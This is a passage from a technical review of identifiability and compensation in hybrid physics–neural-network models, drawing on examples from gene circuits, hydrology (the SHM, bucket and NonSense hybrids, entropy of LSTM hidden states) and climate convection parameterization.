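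Loman and colleagues confirmed this in a numerical experiment. They simulated the loop from eight starting points with c = 0.8, d = 0.3 and an S-shaped f, and took 26 noise-free readings from each run. They then replaced f with a small neural network, fitted the model many times and compared the 25 best fits. With readings of X₁, every recovered function matched the true one, and the fitted model also predicted the hidden X₂ correctly. With readings of X₂, the model fitted the data just as well, but its predictions of X₁ were wrong and the recovered functions varied widely, roughly by an added linear term, as expected from the algebra.

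More readings of X₂ wouldn't help, but some information that is easier to get would. If the experimenter knows the starting value of X₁, the second equation at time zero gives d = (X₁ − X₂′)/X₂, and c and f follow. Knowing that the two substances decay at the same rate is also enough. The coefficient c + d is then 2d, which fixes d and leaves f as the only unknown.

### Ambiguity between functions, and within one

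With two unknown functions, a change in one can hide a change in the other. Loman and colleagues give this example, in which only X₂ is available to measure:

X₁′ = f(X₂) + d·X₁

X₂′ = X₁ − g(X₂)

Raise d by an amount δ and add δ·X₂ to g. The measurements stay the same if f changes by

−δ·g(X₂) − (d + δ)·δ·X₂

The first term matters most. In the activation loop, the error tilted f but left its curvature unchanged. Here the correction contains g, so if g is curved, even the shape of the recovered f is unreliable.

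More unknown functions do not always create more ambiguity. Loman and Baker simulated a common gene circuit of three substances with one activating and one repressing function. They measured all three substances and replaced both functions with networks. The fits recovered both functions, and replacing one hardly affected how well they recovered the other.

A function can also be ambiguous when it is the only unknown in the model. Consider

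X₁′ = f(X₂) − X₁

X₂′ = (X₁ − 1)·X₂

where the experimenter again measures only X₁. The second equation holds equally well for any multiple of X₂. Doubling X₂ throughout and replacing f(X₂) by f(X₂/2) leaves X₁ exactly as it was. The data give the shape of f but not its horizontal scale, because nobody knows the units of the hidden variable.

In other models, such as the bucket model of a catchment, the data can determine the function's shape but not its horizontal position. Perfect records of rain, evaporation and river flow give every change in storage through dS/dt = P − E − Q, but they don't give the initial storage, so the position of the outflow curve along the storage axis remains unknown. Kirchner's method avoids this problem by estimating the sensitivity dQ/dS as a function of flow, which doesn't depend on the initial storage.

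Sometimes the data narrow the unknown function to a few candidates. If dX/dt = f(X)², then f and −f fit the data equally well, and the sign can also switch wherever f is zero. If f crosses zero twice, eight continuous functions fit. Requiring the function to be smooth leaves two.

Conservation of material can remove an ambiguity, because a flow out of one store and into another appears in two equations. Loman and colleagues analyse a reaction network in which X₂ turns into X₁ at the unknown rate f(X₂):

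X₁′ = f(X₂) − d·X₁

X₂′ = X₁ − f(X₂)

Measuring X₂ alone determines both f and d, unless d equals 1 or f is a straight line. An error in f would now have to cancel in both equations. Many hydrological models have this structure, since the water that drains from the soil is the water that enters the groundwater.

### What side knowledge can restore

The Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey shows how a simple fact can make the unknown functions unique. Loman and colleagues write it with X₁ for the prey and X₂ for the predators:

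X₁′ = α·X₁ + f(X₁, X₂)

X₂′ = g(X₁, X₂) + δ·X₂

Prey multiply at the rate α when left alone, and predators die off without food at a rate set by the negative number δ. The functions f and g describe how predation affects each species. This seems similar to the soil moisture model, where each network absorbed the known term beside it. If the model uses a wrong growth rate α*, f should be able to compensate by gaining the term (α − α*)·X₁.

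But predation requires both species, so f and g must be zero whenever either is absent. This rules out the extra term (α − α*)·X₁, which isn't zero when there are prey but no predators. Prey without predators grow at exactly α·X₁, so their growth determines α. Data on predators without prey determine δ in the same way. Once α and δ are known, perfect data on both species determine f and g.

The argument relies on what happens when one species is missing. If a real data set always contains plenty of both, a flexible network can fit the data with the wrong α, and its output can still drop to zero where there are no data. An ecologist who wants to learn f would benefit from including some enclosures with prey and no predators.

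If the ecologist counts only the prey, α is still identifiable but δ, f and g are not. The data then determine the hidden predator population only up to a multiple and a power. If we also assume that the predators' gain is proportional to the prey's loss, only the multiple remains unknown, because twice as many predators, each eating half as much, would have the same effect on the prey.

Loman and colleagues did these analyses by hand, on models with one or two variables. It isn't clear how well the method scales to larger models. Software can run the test automatically for parameters, but no software yet does this for functions. A hydrological model with several stores, a network and a single gauge is much harder to analyse than any model in the paper.

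### Choosing the smallest learned term

A common remedy is to use a rule to choose one of the many possible splits. *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting* (2020) chooses the split with the smallest learned term, so that the known equations explain as much as possible. It proves that such a term exists and is unique under mild conditions, and concludes that the method infers the "correct" split and recovers the proper physical parameters.

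The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Take the earlier example, in which the true decay rate is 0.5, and suppose there are data at X = 1 and X = 2. The total rate of change is 0.5 at the first point and 0.6 at the second. For any decay rate d, the learned term has to supply 0.5 + d and 0.6 + 2d. The rule minimises its squared size:

(0.5 + d)² + (0.6 + 2d)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 3.4 + 10d = 0, so d = −0.34. This solution is unique, but even its sign is wrong, since a negative decay rate means that the substance grows on its own. The learned term shrinks to 0.16 and −0.08, although the true production is 1 and 1.6. If the modeller requires d to be nonnegative, the rule gives d = 0, which means no decay.

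The error has a simple formula. For this model the rule returns

true d − Σ f(X)·X / Σ X²

where the sums run over the data. The fraction is 4.2/5 = 0.84 here, and 0.5 − 0.84 = −0.34. The rule is right only if the unknown process, multiplied by the known term, averages to zero over the data. Otherwise the known term takes credit for whatever part of the unknown process resembles it. The result also depends on where the data happen to lie. A third observation at X = 3 would move the estimate from −0.34 to about −0.19, even though neither the substance nor the rule had changed.

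In *Hybrid additive modeling with partial dependence*, Claes, Huynh-Thu and Geurts tested the rule on three simulated systems. They trained the known and learned parts together, with and without a penalty on the size of the learned part. Lower numbers are better in every column of the table, and the last two columns give the logarithm of the forecast error.

| System | Error in known part, no penalty | Error in known part, penalty | Forecast error, no penalty | Forecast error, penalty |
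|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | 0.25 | 0.0000012 | −5.22 | −5.45 |
| Damped pendulum | 0.23 | 0.0055 | −7.68 | −5.98 |
| Reaction and diffusion | 0.000012 | 0.00055 | −3.62 | −2.96 |

The penalty greatly improved the known part in two systems but made it about 47 times worse in the third. It also made forecasts worse in two of the three systems. Claes and colleagues report that the results are very sensitive to the strength of the penalty.

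The formula above suggests why the pendulum is a favourable case. The effect of gravity depends on the pendulum's position and the unknown friction depends on its velocity, and position and velocity are nearly uncorrelated over a full swing. In the third system, where two substances spread and react, the known spreading and the unknown reactions depend on the same concentrations, so their effects overlap.

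Correlated inputs cause the same problem outside differential equations. In another test, Claes and colleagues generated data from y = −0.5·x₀ + x₁ plus noise, with x₀ and x₁ strongly correlated. They treated the x₀ term as the known part, with an unknown coefficient. Fitting that part first and giving the remainder to a network should produce a coefficient of about +0.63, because the fitted x₀ term also captures some of the effect of x₁. The measured error in the coefficient was 224 per cent. Alternating between fitting the two parts reduced it only to 187 per cent, but withholding x₀ from the network reduced it to 16 per cent. Withholding x₀ works only if the unknown process doesn't depend on it. In a test where the process did depend on the withheld input, the prediction error rose from 0.35 to 0.56.

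Their own method first fits a flexible model to the whole process. It then averages that model's output over the inputs that the known part does not use, and fits the known formula to the resulting curve. This accounts for correlated inputs, as double machine learning does in causal statistics. The method estimated the known part most accurately for the predators and the pendulum. For reaction and diffusion, where the two parts share inputs, it did worse than joint training without a penalty. It would not separate the two terms of f(X) − d·X either, since both depend on X and there is no other input to average over.

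### Finite and noisy data

A structurally identifiable function may still be impossible to determine in practice. Loman and Baker use two checks. For a parameter, they fix its value, refit everything else including the network, and measure how much the fit worsens. Repeating this over many values gives a profile, and the values at which the log-likelihood stays within 1.92 of its maximum form an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval. A flat profile means that the data do not constrain the parameter. For a function, they fit the model from many random starting points, usually keep 100 to 200 good fits, and plot the recovered functions together.

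If the functions differ, the data do not determine the process. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data do determine it, because there may be other functions that fit but that the network cannot represent or the training procedure does not find. The checks have so far been tested only on simulated data. In the main experiments, a fit counted as good if it matched the data at least as well as the true model did. This makes the test easier than it would be with real data, where the true model is unknown and a scientist needs another threshold.

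Loman and Baker applied the checks to an activation loop with equal decay rates, where perfect data on either substance would determine the function. With modest data on one substance, the decay rate and the function both remained very uncertain. Either of two changes largely removed this uncertainty: measuring the second substance as well, even with more noise, or collecting much denser and cleaner data on the first. In most of these tests, using a network left hardly more uncertainty than using the correct formula with unknown parameters.

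The result was less encouraging for a model of an insect population, where the unknown was how the death rate of larvae depends on crowding. Even with four other rates fixed at their true values, replacing the formula with a network made the estimated birth rate, the recovered function and the predicted number of eggs much less accurate. As the data improved, the estimated birth rate improved more slowly than the other two. Determining a parameter well therefore does not guarantee determining the function well, or vice versa.

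Constraining the network can recover much of the loss. In a chain of four substances, each repressing the next, Loman and Baker measured only the last one. An unconstrained network predicted the other three badly. A network whose output could only decrease, and only between the true upper and lower limits, did almost as well as a model given the exact function. It also determined the decay rate better than a model given the correct formula with unknown parameters. Few scientists will know such tight limits, and the formula could have used them too, but the example shows that knowing the rough shape of a function can help a lot.

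A narrow confidence interval can also be wrong. Loman and Baker simulated an epidemic in which infections did not rise in proportion to the number of infected people, then fitted a standard model that assumes they do. The model matched the infection data closely and gave a narrow interval for the recovery rate. But the interval was centred on the wrong value, and the predicted outbreak was too large. When they replaced the infection formula with a neural network, the interval was only slightly wider and was consistent with the true value. The flexible model was safer here because the error in the fixed formula had biased the estimated recovery rate.

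### What convergence theorems add

Another line of theory asks whether training gets closer to the right answer as networks, data and computing time grow. Song, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Error Estimates and Convergence Analysis for Learning Mechanism–AI Coupled Dynamical Systems*, prove a result of this kind for models whose known parameters and starting state are fixed in advance. Their main theorems cover a learned term that varies with time, within set limits on its size and on how fast it can change. The excess error of the trained model is at most the sum of four parts:

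- the network's inability to match the best function exactly
- the error of the numerical solver
- the error from having a finite sample
- the gap between the training result and the best possible fit

If all four parts shrink to zero, the learned term approaches the set of best solutions. It approaches one particular function only if that set has a single member, so identifiability is still needed. Longer training doesn't guarantee that the fourth part disappears, since training can get stuck.

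Song and colleagues give an example in which the solution is unique. In a model of an epidemic, S, I and R are the shares of people who are susceptible, infected and recovered, and β(t) is an unknown transmission rate. The starting shares and the recovery rate γ are known, and only I is available as data. Adding up recoveries over time gives R, and S is whatever remains. The transmission rate then follows:

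β(t) = (I′ + γ·I) / (S·I)

With 128 noisy observations, the fit recovered the transmission rate β with a typical error of 0.016, while the true rate ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. This requires fixing the recovery rate γ. If γ were unknown, the same formula would give a different β(t) for each value of γ, and every pair would reproduce the same infections. As with the self-activating substance, the learned transmission rate would compensate for errors in the recovery rate.

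The numerical solver can also distort a learned function. Song and colleagues refitted the same observations with shorter and shorter time steps. Shortening the step from 0.2 to 0.0125 lowered the training error by less than 1 per cent, but the true error in the infection curve by a factor of about 62. With long steps, the fitted transmission rate had partly compensated for the solver's errors. A modeller who wants to interpret a learned function can check for this problem by refitting with a shorter step and seeing whether the function changes.

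## Does the learned component keep to the known physics or override it?

A learned function can absorb a known term beside it without any loss of fit, as the proofs for f(X) − d·X show. The proofs do not show how often this happens when people train hybrid models on real rivers. One way to find out is to couple a network to implausible equations and see whether the predictions get worse. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket*, coupled an LSTM to three models of British rivers, one of them deliberately implausible. The LSTM reset the models' parameters every day but left their equations unchanged. Changing a parameter daily can still have much of the effect of using a different equation.

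### How a changing parameter can replace an equation

The simplest of the three models is a single bucket with the outflow Q = S/k. Resetting k every day lets the model produce almost any flow that the bucket has water for. Because k can lie anywhere between 1 and 500 days, a bucket holding 100 mm can release anything from 0.2 to 100 mm in a day. The network also has the information to set k well, because it receives the same weather data as an LSTM that predicts the river's flow on its own.

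The main remaining constraint is the water balance, since water that leaves the bucket today isn't there tomorrow. Even this constraint is somewhat loose, because the network also multiplies evaporation by a daily factor between 0 and 1.5.

A referee proposed testing an even simpler model, Q = c·P, in which Q is the river's flow, P is the day's rain and a network sets c. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues replied that it would very likely perform about as well as an LSTM, because all the skill would come from c. But on a day without rain, this formula gives zero flow for any value of c, and most rivers keep flowing. So even a single bucket contributes something by carrying water from wet days to dry ones.

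### A standard model, a single bucket and a nonsensical one

The standard model in the study is SHM (Simple Hydrological Model), which is closely related to HBV. It has eight parameters and five stores: snow, soil, fast flow, interflow (water that drains through the ground at medium speed) and baseflow. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues created the implausible model, NonSense, by removing the fast-flow store and reordering the others. Rain and meltwater first enter the baseflow store, then the interflow store, then the soil, and then reach the river.

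They trained the hybrids on river flow from 1980 to 1997 and tested them on 669 catchments from 1998 to 2008. For comparison, they also calibrated the models with fixed parameters. For SHM, they tried two calibration methods in every catchment and kept the better result, so the hybrid was not compared with a poorly calibrated model.

| Model | Median NSE, fixed parameters | Median NSE, parameters reset daily | Correlation with soil moisture, parameters reset daily |
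|---|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| NonSense | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

An LSTM on its own scored 0.87. With fixed parameters, the three models rank as a hydrologist would expect. With daily parameters, the bucket scores higher than SHM and comes within 0.01 of the LSTM, and NonSense beats the fixed version of SHM in 60 per cent of catchments. A modeller who used these scores to decide how British catchments work would conclude that they have one store. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues advise against using such scores to choose between model structures.

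Dams and water withdrawals don't explain the result, because it also held in 60 near-natural catchments large enough for daily data to capture their floods. There, the hybrids scored 0.87 with SHM, 0.88 with the bucket and 0.82 with NonSense, while SHM with fixed parameters scored 0.76.

The prescribed structure still made some difference. NonSense scored lower than the other two hybrids, apparently because its long chain of stores delays the water. Training shortened the delay by pushing the drainage times of the first two stores to the lowest values allowed, and wider limits might have improved the score further. How far a network can override the equations therefore depends partly on the ranges set for the parameters. Without any ranges, however, the LSTM failed to find parameters that gave a working model.

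Conservation of mass also held, but it made predictions worse in some catchments. The SHM hybrid had an NSE below zero in 44 catchments, compared with only three for the LSTM. SHM with fixed parameters also did worst in 37 of those 44, which suggests a problem with the rainfall or evaporation data. An LSTM can learn to correct for records that show too little rain, but a model that conserves water cannot add the missing amount. This is a disadvantage for forecasting, but it is also the study's clearest evidence that the network could not override a physical law.

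### Soil moisture as a test of the structure

Supporters of hybrid models often cite agreement with quantities not used in training, as Feng and colleagues did with evaporation. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared the water in each model's soil store (or its only store) with soil moisture from ERA5-Land, a reanalysis that reconstructs past conditions by running a land model on weather data. The three correlations in the table are close together, so agreement with soil moisture did not show which model had the sound structure.

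The likely reason is that rain wets the soil and evaporation dries it, and all three models receive the same rain and potential evaporation. A referee added that correlation is a weak measure for data with a regular cycle. Two series that both peak in winter will correlate even if they have little else in common.

SHM with fixed parameters also had a median correlation of 0.86, so the network improved the river flow estimates but not the soil moisture estimates. An LSTM without any soil equation contains much of the same information. Lees and coauthors trained a small extra model, called a probe, to estimate soil moisture from an LSTM's internal numbers, and reached a correlation of 0.90. SHM has the practical advantage that it needs no soil moisture data, while the probe needs some for training, but this doesn't show that SHM's equations are right.

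The evidence is better that the network used the sound model much as its designers intended. Soil moisture in the SHM hybrid had a median correlation of 0.96 with soil moisture in the fixed version. In one catchment, the two parameters that hold water back in the soil rose in dry periods and fell in wet ones, a plausible seasonal pattern. In another, most parameters changed rapidly from day to day. The network raised the NSE there from 0.73 to 0.90, about four times the gain in the first catchment.

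Acuña Espinoza and colleagues interpret the rapid changes as compensation for something that SHM lacks, since a perfect model would need only constant parameters. They say that daily parameters "partially" compromise the physical interpretation. That seems fair, although the detailed evidence on parameters comes from only two catchments.

### Entropy as a measure of the network's contribution

In *When physics gets in the way*, Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to detect compensation that works for any number of catchments. They retrained the three hybrids with a slightly different procedure and examined the LSTM's hidden states, the 64 internal numbers from which its last layer calculates each day's parameters. If the prescribed equations suit a river, constant parameters are enough and the hidden states hardly need to change, but if the equations are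 wrong, the parameters have to vary with the weather to compensate, and the hidden states vary too.

They measure this variation by its entropy:

H = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

Here p(x) is the probability density of the values that occur. For a number spread evenly over a range of width w, the entropy is log w. A width of 1 gives 0, a width of 0.1 gives about −2.3, and a number that never changes gives minus infinity. Negative values are normal, and a more negative value means less variation. For 64 numbers at once, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues estimate the entropy from how close each day's set of hidden states is to the most similar sets on other days.

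Measuring the entropy of the parameters themselves favours models with more parameters, although it seems more direct. Three independent parameters, each spread over a width of 0.1, have a joint entropy of about −6.9. Adding a fourth that stays within a width of 0.01 lowers this to about −11.5, although the first three vary as much as before. Measuring the entropy of the hidden states avoids this problem because every model has the same number of them. A plain LSTM has them too, so it can serve as a benchmark. A hybrid's equations apparently make the prediction easier if its entropy is lower than the LSTM's, and harder if it is higher.

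The first test used an artificial river for which the true equation was known. It had one store with the outflow

Q = S^1.2 / 24

and real rain and evaporation from five British catchments. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues generated the flow from this equation and trained eight hybrids on it, each with a different prescribed structure. All eight fitted the flow almost perfectly, so the NSE could not distinguish between them.

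The parameter values could show whether the network was overriding the prescribed equation. When that equation was the true one, the network kept the parameters almost constant and recovered their true values, including the exponent of 1.2 and the divisor of 24. When the prescribed outflow was linear, Q = S/k, the network had to vary k to match the true flow. An exact match requires k = 24/S^0.2, which is about 15 when the store holds 10 mm and about 9.6 when it holds 100 mm. In the experiment, k did rise in dry periods and fall in wet ones. One hybrid had the true equation plus an unnecessary threshold, and the network set the threshold to zero.

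The hidden-state entropy ranked the models sensibly. It was lowest for the true equation. The four hybrids that contained the true equation plus superfluous parts also had lower entropy than the plain LSTM, and the three hybrids that lacked it had higher entropy than the LSTM. The test was easy, though, because the data had no noise and several of the candidates contained the true equation.

### What happened on real rivers

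In the British data, the plain LSTM had the lowest entropy in 91 per cent of the 671 catchments. Its median entropy was −151, compared with −128 for the NonSense hybrid, −113 for SHM and −111 for the bucket. SHM, the model a hydrologist would choose, had the lowest entropy in only eight catchments. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues conclude that the prescribed equations generally made the prediction harder, and that the hybrids performed well because the network compensated for them.

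One structure may simply not suit so many different rivers. *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (2026) notes that hybrid models generally prescribe the same structure for every catchment. SHM does seem adequate for some. In *Author's response* (2025), part of the published review of their paper, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues give two examples:

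| Catchment | NSE, fixed SHM | NSE, SHM hybrid | NSE, LSTM | Entropy, SHM hybrid | Entropy, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85001 | 0.900 | 0.923 | 0.921 | −133 | −119 |
| 94001 | 0.926 | 0.957 | 0.935 | −129 | −121 |

Fixed parameters already predict both rivers well, letting them change daily adds little, and the entropy is lower than the LSTM's. The three results agree here, so together they are more convincing than any one alone.

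Two reviewers, Blougouras and Jiang (2025), questioned the choice of benchmark. They argued that modellers usually add a network to help the equations, whereas the entropy study tests whether the equations help the network. From the first point of view, the hybrid succeeds because it predicts much better than SHM with fixed parameters. In *Reply to RC1* (2025), Álvarez Chaves and colleagues accept both points of view, but add that the question changes once the plain LSTM predicts best. Someone who only needs the river flow has little reason to add SHM to an LSTM, but someone who wants soil moisture or a water balance still has a reason to, if those quantities represent what their labels suggest.

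### How the network bypassed the stores

Catchment 73014 shows how a label can mislead. All three hybrids predict this river about equally well, and the NonSense hybrid has the lowest entropy, below even the plain LSTM. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues plotted the daily parameter values and the water in each store to find out why.

With fixed parameters, the three stores of NonSense act in series. Each smooths and delays the flow, so the peaks are far too low by the time the water leaves the soil. In the hybrid, the level of the baseflow store hardly changes, so the store releases about as much as it receives and no longer delays the water much. At a flood peak in January 2005, the network sharply changed this store's drainage parameter to make the simulated flow match the river's.

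The soil store lost its function in a different way. It uses HBV's runoff formula, inflow × (S/F)^β, where S is the water in the soil and F is the soil's capacity. The network made F follow S closely, so (S/F)^β stays near 1 whatever the value of β, and nearly all the water that enters the soil leaves again. In the fixed model F was 399 mm, but in the hybrid it averaged 84 mm and varied with the weather. A value that changes from day to day with the wetness of the soil can hardly be the soil's capacity.

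The remaining structure is roughly a single store with a delay, much closer to the bucket model than to the structure the modellers prescribed. SHM changed as well, since its hybrid left the baseflow store unused in this catchment and sent most of the water through the fast store. Yet the fixed version already predicted the river well, and the two simulated flow records look so similar that nobody would have noticed the change from the predictions.

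In *Review for HESS manuscript* (2025), an anonymous referee saw this as proof that networks are "lazy", arguing that they take the easiest route to a good prediction and need special effort to learn the true relations. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues replied in *Reply to RC2* (2025) that the easiest route may be the better model. If one store is enough to model a river, a network that bypasses the other two has found a simpler description, much as the network in the artificial example set the unneeded threshold to zero.

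That is a reasonable hypothesis, but unlike the artificial example, catchment 73014 has no known answer to check it against. The simplified structure also relies on parameters that change daily, so the network may account for some of the catchment's real behaviour. A direct test would be to run the simplified structure on its own with fixed parameters and see how well it predicts the river's flow. If it did well, overriding the known physics would have led to a better process-based model.

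In *On behalf of Keith Beven*, Beven warns that hybrid models invite circular reasoning when people build in an incorrect structure instead of real information. For example, a modeller who treated the soil store in the NonSense hybrid as real would report a soil capacity that exists only because someone prescribed it.

### Why low entropy does not prove that the physics held

The NonSense hybrid had the lowest median entropy of the three hybrids, although nobody thinks its structure is right. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues suggest that this is because the network can easily turn several adjustable stores into something else, while a single bucket is so simple and rigid that the network has to keep correcting it. Low entropy can therefore mean either that the equations were suitable or that the network could easily get around them. Telling these apart requires looking at the parameters. If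 they stay nearly constant, the equations are probably suitable, but if they vary with the stores or the weather, as in catchment 73014, the network has probably overridden the equations.

High entropy is ambiguous too. The anonymous referee objected that entropy "measures variability, not correctness", and that noisy data or a variable catchment could require changing parameters even if the equations were right. The referee also imagined a network that learns to ignore a badly flawed part of a model and route the water elsewhere, which might lower the entropy without making the model more realistic. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues agreed that single values are hard to interpret but defended comparisons between models of the same catchment.

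Even these comparisons have a weakness, because entropy depends on the scale of the numbers. If all 64 hidden states varied in the same pattern over half their previous range, their joint entropy would fall by 64 × log 2, or about 44, yet doubling the last layer's weights would give the same output. The hybrids' medians are 23 to 40 above the LSTM's, so a difference in scale could produce gaps of this size without any difference in compensation. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues consider the networks comparable because all their hidden states lie between −1 and 1, but two networks may use different parts of that range. The hybrids also pass their outputs through an S-shaped function that keeps each parameter within its limits, which may require their hidden states to vary more.

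In the synthetic test, four models ranked in the same order with five hidden states as with ten. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend on the size of the network, but it doesn't show that the result holds at a larger scale. The test also required all models to perform equally well, and the paper acknowledges that they don't across the 671 catchments. This weakens the 91 per cent figure as evidence. The plots from catchment 73014 are more persuasive because they show the compensation itself.

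Another experiment in the paper supports the same conclusion. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues gave an LSTM the output of already calibrated models, including their stores and flows, and had it predict streamflow. The output of NonSense lowered the network's entropy in nearly 80 per cent of catchments, more often than the output of the sound model did. It evidently made the task easier, perhaps because of the way NonSense delays the rain, but it can't have done so by describing the catchment correctly.

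### How many parameters should vary?

Both British studies let the network reset every parameter every day, which gives it the most freedom to compensate. The anonymous referee considered this a mistake that developers of hybrid models had already warned about. In 2022, for instance, Feng and colleagues let only two of HBV's parameters change daily. Ji and colleagues kept all of them fixed in the version of their global model that treats each catchment as a single unit.

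In response, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues added a version of SHM in which only β, the exponent in the soil formula, changes daily. It predicted slightly better than SHM with fixed parameters and worse than the full hybrid. With seven of the eight parameters fixed, the network is far less able to bypass the stores, yet its entropy was higher than in the full hybrid. They attribute this to the network having only one parameter through which to correct the whole model. That is plausible, but it also means that entropy doesn't measure how much of the prescribed physics survives, because a network can vary a great deal while changing little of that physics.

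Daily changes to the parameters added only about 0.02 to the median NSE of the sixteen-copy HBV in 2022, so modellers can avoid much of the problem by dropping these changes, with little loss of accuracy. In *An argument for parsimony in differentiable hydrologic models*, Poudel and Steinschneider (2026) went further and replaced the LSTM with a simpler network that receives only a catchment's fixed attributes, not its weather, so the parameters never change. On 531 US catchments, sixteen copies of HBV with these parameters performed about as well as sixteen copies with parameters from an LSTM.

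Poudel and Steinschneider also examined an LSTM whose parameters could differ from one stretch of the training record to the next. Most parameters hardly changed, and using the changing values instead of a fixed set did not improve the predictions, even when the parameters could change daily. They therefore suspect that the variation reflects equifinality and only looks like a seasonal process. In the published review, they limit this conclusion to their own kind of LSTM, which excludes networks trained to reset the parameters at every time step, as in the British studies.

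Fixed parameters remove one route for compensation, but they don't make a model easy to interpret. Acuña Espinoza, who reviewed the paper, pointed out that sixteen copies of HBV have 320 parameters and about 48 to 64 stores, and asked what anyone could tell a water manager from them. Poudel and Steinschneider conceded that claiming full interpretability would oversell the model. They defended more limited benefits, arguing that the model conserves water, that hydrologists can check its soil moisture and evaporation against other data, and that it can show that wet soil or melting snow came before a flood. The NonSense result weakens the argument about checking against other data, at least for soil moisture.

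### Training on more than river flow

A network has less freedom if it must match several measured quantities. The hybrids in the British studies were trained only on river flow, so a store could fill and empty in any way that produced the right flow. Training on snow, evaporation or groundwater data as well would penalise some of these solutions, just as measuring a second substance removed much of the uncertainty in Loman and Baker's activation loop. Adding only soil moisture data may not be enough, since NonSense matched soil moisture well without being trained on it.

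The anonymous referee proposed using an artificial river whose evaporation, snow, soil moisture and baseflow are all known, to test whether the nonsensical structure could still perform as well as the correct one if a network had to match all of them. Blougouras and Jiang also urged Álvarez Chaves and colleagues to explain why they considered only river flow, and noted that other researchers already train hybrids on several variables. In *Author's response*, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues agree that this is the right approach for a model that should represent the whole water cycle faithfully, but add that it is not yet standard practice. They left the experiment to future work because their paper was meant to explain the 2024 results. The referee still opposed publication after the second round, but the editor accepted the paper in December 2025.

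The referee also asked for tests on rivers without gauges, where the prescribed equations might help more than they do on rivers with long records. The British studies tested their models on new years from the same rivers, so they do not contradict Feng and colleagues' finding that differentiable HBV beat an LSTM when whole regions were missing from the training data. *Physics-Informed, Differentiable Hydrologic Models for Capturing Unseen Extreme Events* (2026) also concludes that a prescribed structure can improve predictions of floods unlike those in the training data. Such a benefit could come from the water balance alone, which even the NonSense hybrid obeys. To show that the rest of the structure helps, a modeller would have to run the same tests with a nonsensical model as well.

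## How does a model come to rely on a spurious relation?

Even when a hybrid model keeps its prescribed equations, its learned component can base its predictions on the wrong inputs. Training favours any input that helps to predict the output, whatever the reason for the correlation. The input and the output may share a common cause. For example, steep land can account for both forest cover and sudden floods. The input may also be an effect of the output, or two inputs may be so closely correlated in the data that fitting the model doesn't reveal which one affects the output.

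### A missing variable

Suppose that a river's flow Y depends only on the rain Z that falls in the hills, and that Y = 2Z. Nobody records Z, but there is a cheap rain gauge whose reading X equals Z plus a random error. Take all three as deviations from their averages, and let Z have a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.25. X and Y have only Z in common, so their covariance is 2, and the variance of X is 1.25. The best straight line for predicting Y from X has the slope

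covariance of X and Y / variance of X = 2 / 1.25 = 1.6

The prediction error is 2Z − 1.6X, which equals 0.4Z − 1.6 × (gauge error) and has a variance of 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8. Y has a variance of 4, so the line explains 80 per cent of Y's variance. This is an R² of 0.8, calculated with the same formula as the NSE.

That is good enough for forecasting, but the slope doesn't mean that raising X by 1 would raise Y by 1.6. Pouring a jug of water into the gauge raises X and does nothing to the river. Testing on held-out years can't reveal this, because nobody poured water into the gauge in those years either.

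The relation can also break down even if the river's behaviour does not change. If the gauge deteriorates and the variance of its error rises to 4, the same line's errors have a variance of 0.16 + 10.24 = 10.4. Its R² is now 1 − 10.4/4 = −1.6, so it does worse than always predicting the mean. If the modeller had recorded Z and used both inputs, the fitted weights would have been 2 for Z and zero for X, and the gauge's deterioration would not have affected the predictions.

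### Convection and the moisture it leaves behind

Climate modellers ran into the second problem when a network used an effect as if it were a cause. A climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes that are typically 25 to 200 km wide. Convection, the rising of warm, moist air that builds thunderclouds, happens on a much smaller scale, so the model needs a subgrid parameterization, a component that estimates how convection heats and dries each column of boxes.

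Brenowitz and Bretherton (2019), in *Spatially Extended Tests of a Neural Network Parametrization Trained by Coarse-graining*, trained a network to do this. Their data came from a simulation of an ocean-covered planet on a 4 km grid, fine enough for storms to form without a parameterization. They averaged 80 days of its output over boxes 160 km wide. For each column, the network received the temperature and moisture at every height, the sea surface temperature and the incoming sunlight. It predicted the heating and moistening that the coarse model's equations did not account for, including the effects of radiation and turbulence as well as convection.

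An earlier network of theirs had run stably in a single column whose surroundings followed the stored data. In the full model, where the network's output changed the winds, the simulation crashed within days. Extremely wet storms, each about one grid box wide, appeared in the tropics first.

The trouble came from moisture near the top of the tropical weather layer, more than 10 km up. Convection puts it there, and it disappears again within about three hours, which was also the interval between the saved snapshots. In the data, moist air at that height was therefore a nearly certain sign of heavy rain below, and the network used it to predict the rain. Inside the full model, this created a feedback loop:

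1. A little extra moisture appears high in a tropical column.
2. The network predicts more rain and more heating.
3. The heated air rises faster.
4. The rising air carries more moisture to the top of the column, and the cycle repeats.

If each pass through such a loop multiplies the disturbance by 1.1, it grows about 117-fold in 50 passes. If the factor is 0.9, the disturbance shrinks to about half a per cent of its original size, and convection may never start. An offline test, which scores a network on stored data, can't show either outcome because the stored inputs stay correct whatever the network predicts. Only in an online test, where the network runs inside the full model, do its predictions affect its later inputs.

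To find the cause, Brenowitz and Bretherton calculated the network's linear response, which is the change in each output for a small change in each input:

J = ∂(heating and moistening) / ∂(temperature and moisture at each height)

They used automatic differentiation to evaluate it for the average column at the equator. Adding 1 gram of water per kilogram of air near the top made the network predict more than 10 extra grams of drying per day at every lower level. They compared this with earlier work by Kuang, who had disturbed a cloud-resolving simulation and recorded how its convection responded. In Kuang's results, heating at a given height depends mostly on conditions below it, as expected for clouds that grow from the bottom up. Kuang's responses are a much better standard than held-out data because they came from interventions rather than correlations.

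The remedy was to remove moisture above the 450-millibar level (roughly 6.5 km) and temperature above the 225-millibar level (roughly 11 km) from the network's inputs. The new network's predicted moistening was about ten times less sensitive to its inputs, and the coupled model ran for up to 100 days without crashing. Its forecasts had about half the temperature and moisture errors of a coarse model without a convection scheme.

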